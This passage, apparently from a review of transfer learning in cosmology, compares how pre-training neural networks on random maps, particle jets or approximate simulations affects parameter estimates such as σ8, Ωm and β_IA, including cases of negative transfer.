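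To see which parameters benefited, Saoulis and colleagues divided the spread of each parameter in the simulations by the width of its posterior. A value of 1 means that the network learned nothing. With all 530 simulations, the results were:

| Parameter | Trained from scratch | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| σ8 | 5.41 | 5.67 |
| Ωm | 2.68 | 2.92 |
| w | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Neutrino mass | 1.01 | 1.00 |
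| β_IA | 1.11 | 1.06 |

The last parameter, β_IA, describes how the alignment of galaxies depends on the mass of the dark matter halos around them. Its constraint was slightly weaker after pre-training, though the difference was several times the quoted uncertainty of 0.01. The researchers speculate that this could be negative transfer. The random maps contain no realistic halos, so the network may have learned in pre-training to ignore a signal that appears only in the full simulations.

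If this explanation is right, the cause differs from the one proposed for neutrinos, because the network would have failed to learn a signal at all instead of using it for the wrong parameter. The loss in β_IA also appears with the largest set of full simulations, not just with small sets.

The result for w suggests that including new physics in pre-training, instead of introducing it during fine-tuning, may avoid the problem if a fast method can represent that physics approximately. Changing dark energy goes beyond ΛCDM, but the random maps used for pre-training already included it. The pre-trained network learned to constrain w, which the network trained from scratch hardly managed even with 530 simulations. The neutrino mass also varied in both pre-training and fine-tuning, but these observations contain too little information about it for either network to improve on the range it started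 with.

Freezing the pre-trained layers that condense the data made the lensing network perform worse when there were few simulations, but with 530 it did nearly as well as with full fine-tuning. In the neutrino test, the harm from freezing did not shrink as simulations were added. This difference would make sense if frozen layers mainly cause trouble when fine-tuning introduces a new parameter, since the lensing network estimated the same nine parameters throughout.

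### A network trained on particle collisions

All these networks learned from cosmological data in both stages. *Omnicosmos* (Mikuni, Elsharkawy and Nachman, 2025) instead started from OmniLearned, a network pre-trained to classify and generate jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. The version used has about two million adjustable parameters, which is still small but roughly four times as many as the largest network allowed in the JCAP study. It was pre-trained on one billion jets, about 45,000 times as many examples as the 22,000 ΛCDM simulations.

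A jet is an unordered collection of particles, and one can describe a universe the same way, as a list of the positions of its dark matter halos or galaxies. The researchers replaced the few layers that did not fit the new data, which held less than 0.1% of the weights, and fine-tuned the network to estimate Ωm and σ8. In a separate task, the network predicted how fast each halo moves. They tested it on Quijote and on CAMELS-SAM, a set of gravity simulations to which a simplified model adds galaxies.

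The table gives R² for networks that used all the available training simulations. R² is the share of the variation in a parameter that the network's estimates account for. It is about 0 for blind guesses and 1 for perfect estimates.

| Starting point | Ωm, 600 CAMELS-SAM runs | σ8, 600 CAMELS-SAM runs | Ωm, 19,651 Quijote runs | σ8, 19,651 Quijote runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.838 | 0.868 |
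| Particle jets, all weights fine-tuned | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.849 | 0.871 |
| Particle jets, main layers frozen | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.844 | 0.871 |
| Made-up data | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.829 | 0.855 |

The network pre-trained on jets matched the best earlier result for σ8 using less than 10% of the Quijote simulations. Part of this gain over other methods comes from the network's design, since the same network also did well when trained from random initial weights. Pre-training helped most clearly with a few hundred simulations, and its benefit shrank when thousands were available.

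One of Mikuni and colleagues' control experiments produced negative transfer, though they had not set out to study it. They pre-trained the same network on ten million collections of points drawn from simple bell curves. With 100 Quijote runs to train on, it then returned roughly the average σ8 for every universe, a worse result than starting from random weights. The researchers had frozen the network's main layers, and part of the loss probably occurred because those layers couldn't adapt. But layers frozen after training on jets worked well, so the pre-training data also mattered.

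This is good evidence that a larger and more general network can help in cosmology, but it does not show whether such a network would avoid confusing σ8 with neutrino mass. OmniLearned had never estimated σ8 before fine-tuning, so it had no previously learned rule for σ8 to correct. Its targets were also standard and included no new physics. A direct test would be to fine-tune OmniLearned on the neutrino simulations and compare it with networks pre-trained on ΛCDM.

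### What changed, and what got worse

| Study | Change between training stages | What the network estimated | Reported saving | Did any estimate get worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnaraj and colleagues | ΛCDM to massive neutrinos | Five ΛCDM parameters and neutrino mass | Almost 10 times fewer neutrino runs, with the ordinary spectrum | Yes, σ8 and neutrino mass, with the marked spectrum and few runs |
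| *Transfer learning for multifidelity simulation-based inference in cosmology* | Gravity only to gas and feedback | Ωm and σ8, or all five ΛCDM parameters | 8 to 15 times fewer runs with gas | Not Ωm or σ8 in the two-parameter test |
| Thiele and colleagues | Approximate to full gravity | Five ΛCDM parameters | No factor given | Only combined scores reported |
| Mikuni and colleagues | Particle jets to halos and galaxies | Ωm and σ8; halo velocities | Best earlier σ8 result matched with under 10% of Quijote runs | Not after training on jets; yes after training on made-up data |
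| Saoulis and colleagues | Random maps to full gravity | Seven cosmological and two galaxy alignment parameters | About 10 times fewer full simulations | Possibly β_IA, slightly |
| Yamamoto and Bayer | Approximate gravity to full gravity, with or without gas | Ωm and σ8 | 4.7 to 8.8 times less computing, with 2,000 fast runs | Not in the combined score |

The savings are fairly consistent across inputs, networks and simulations, which makes the JCAP study's tenfold figure more believable. The negative transfer with neutrinos has not been checked in a comparable way, and the later tests that found no harm could have missed it.

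Saoulis and colleagues describe adding parameters, such as feedback, between the two stages as an open problem, and mention that others have tried a simple approach using dummy outputs. They also expect the differences between fast and full simulations to matter more in future surveys. Noise in the Kilo-Degree Survey hides many of these differences, so pre-training on approximate maps may save less as noise falls.

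Yamamoto and Bayer propose moving in stages from fast simulations to simulations with full gravity, and then to ones that also include gas. They also suggest testing other models of feedback, such as the one in SIMBA, and adding approximate gas effects to the fast simulations before pre-training, which would let a network learn about feedback from the start.
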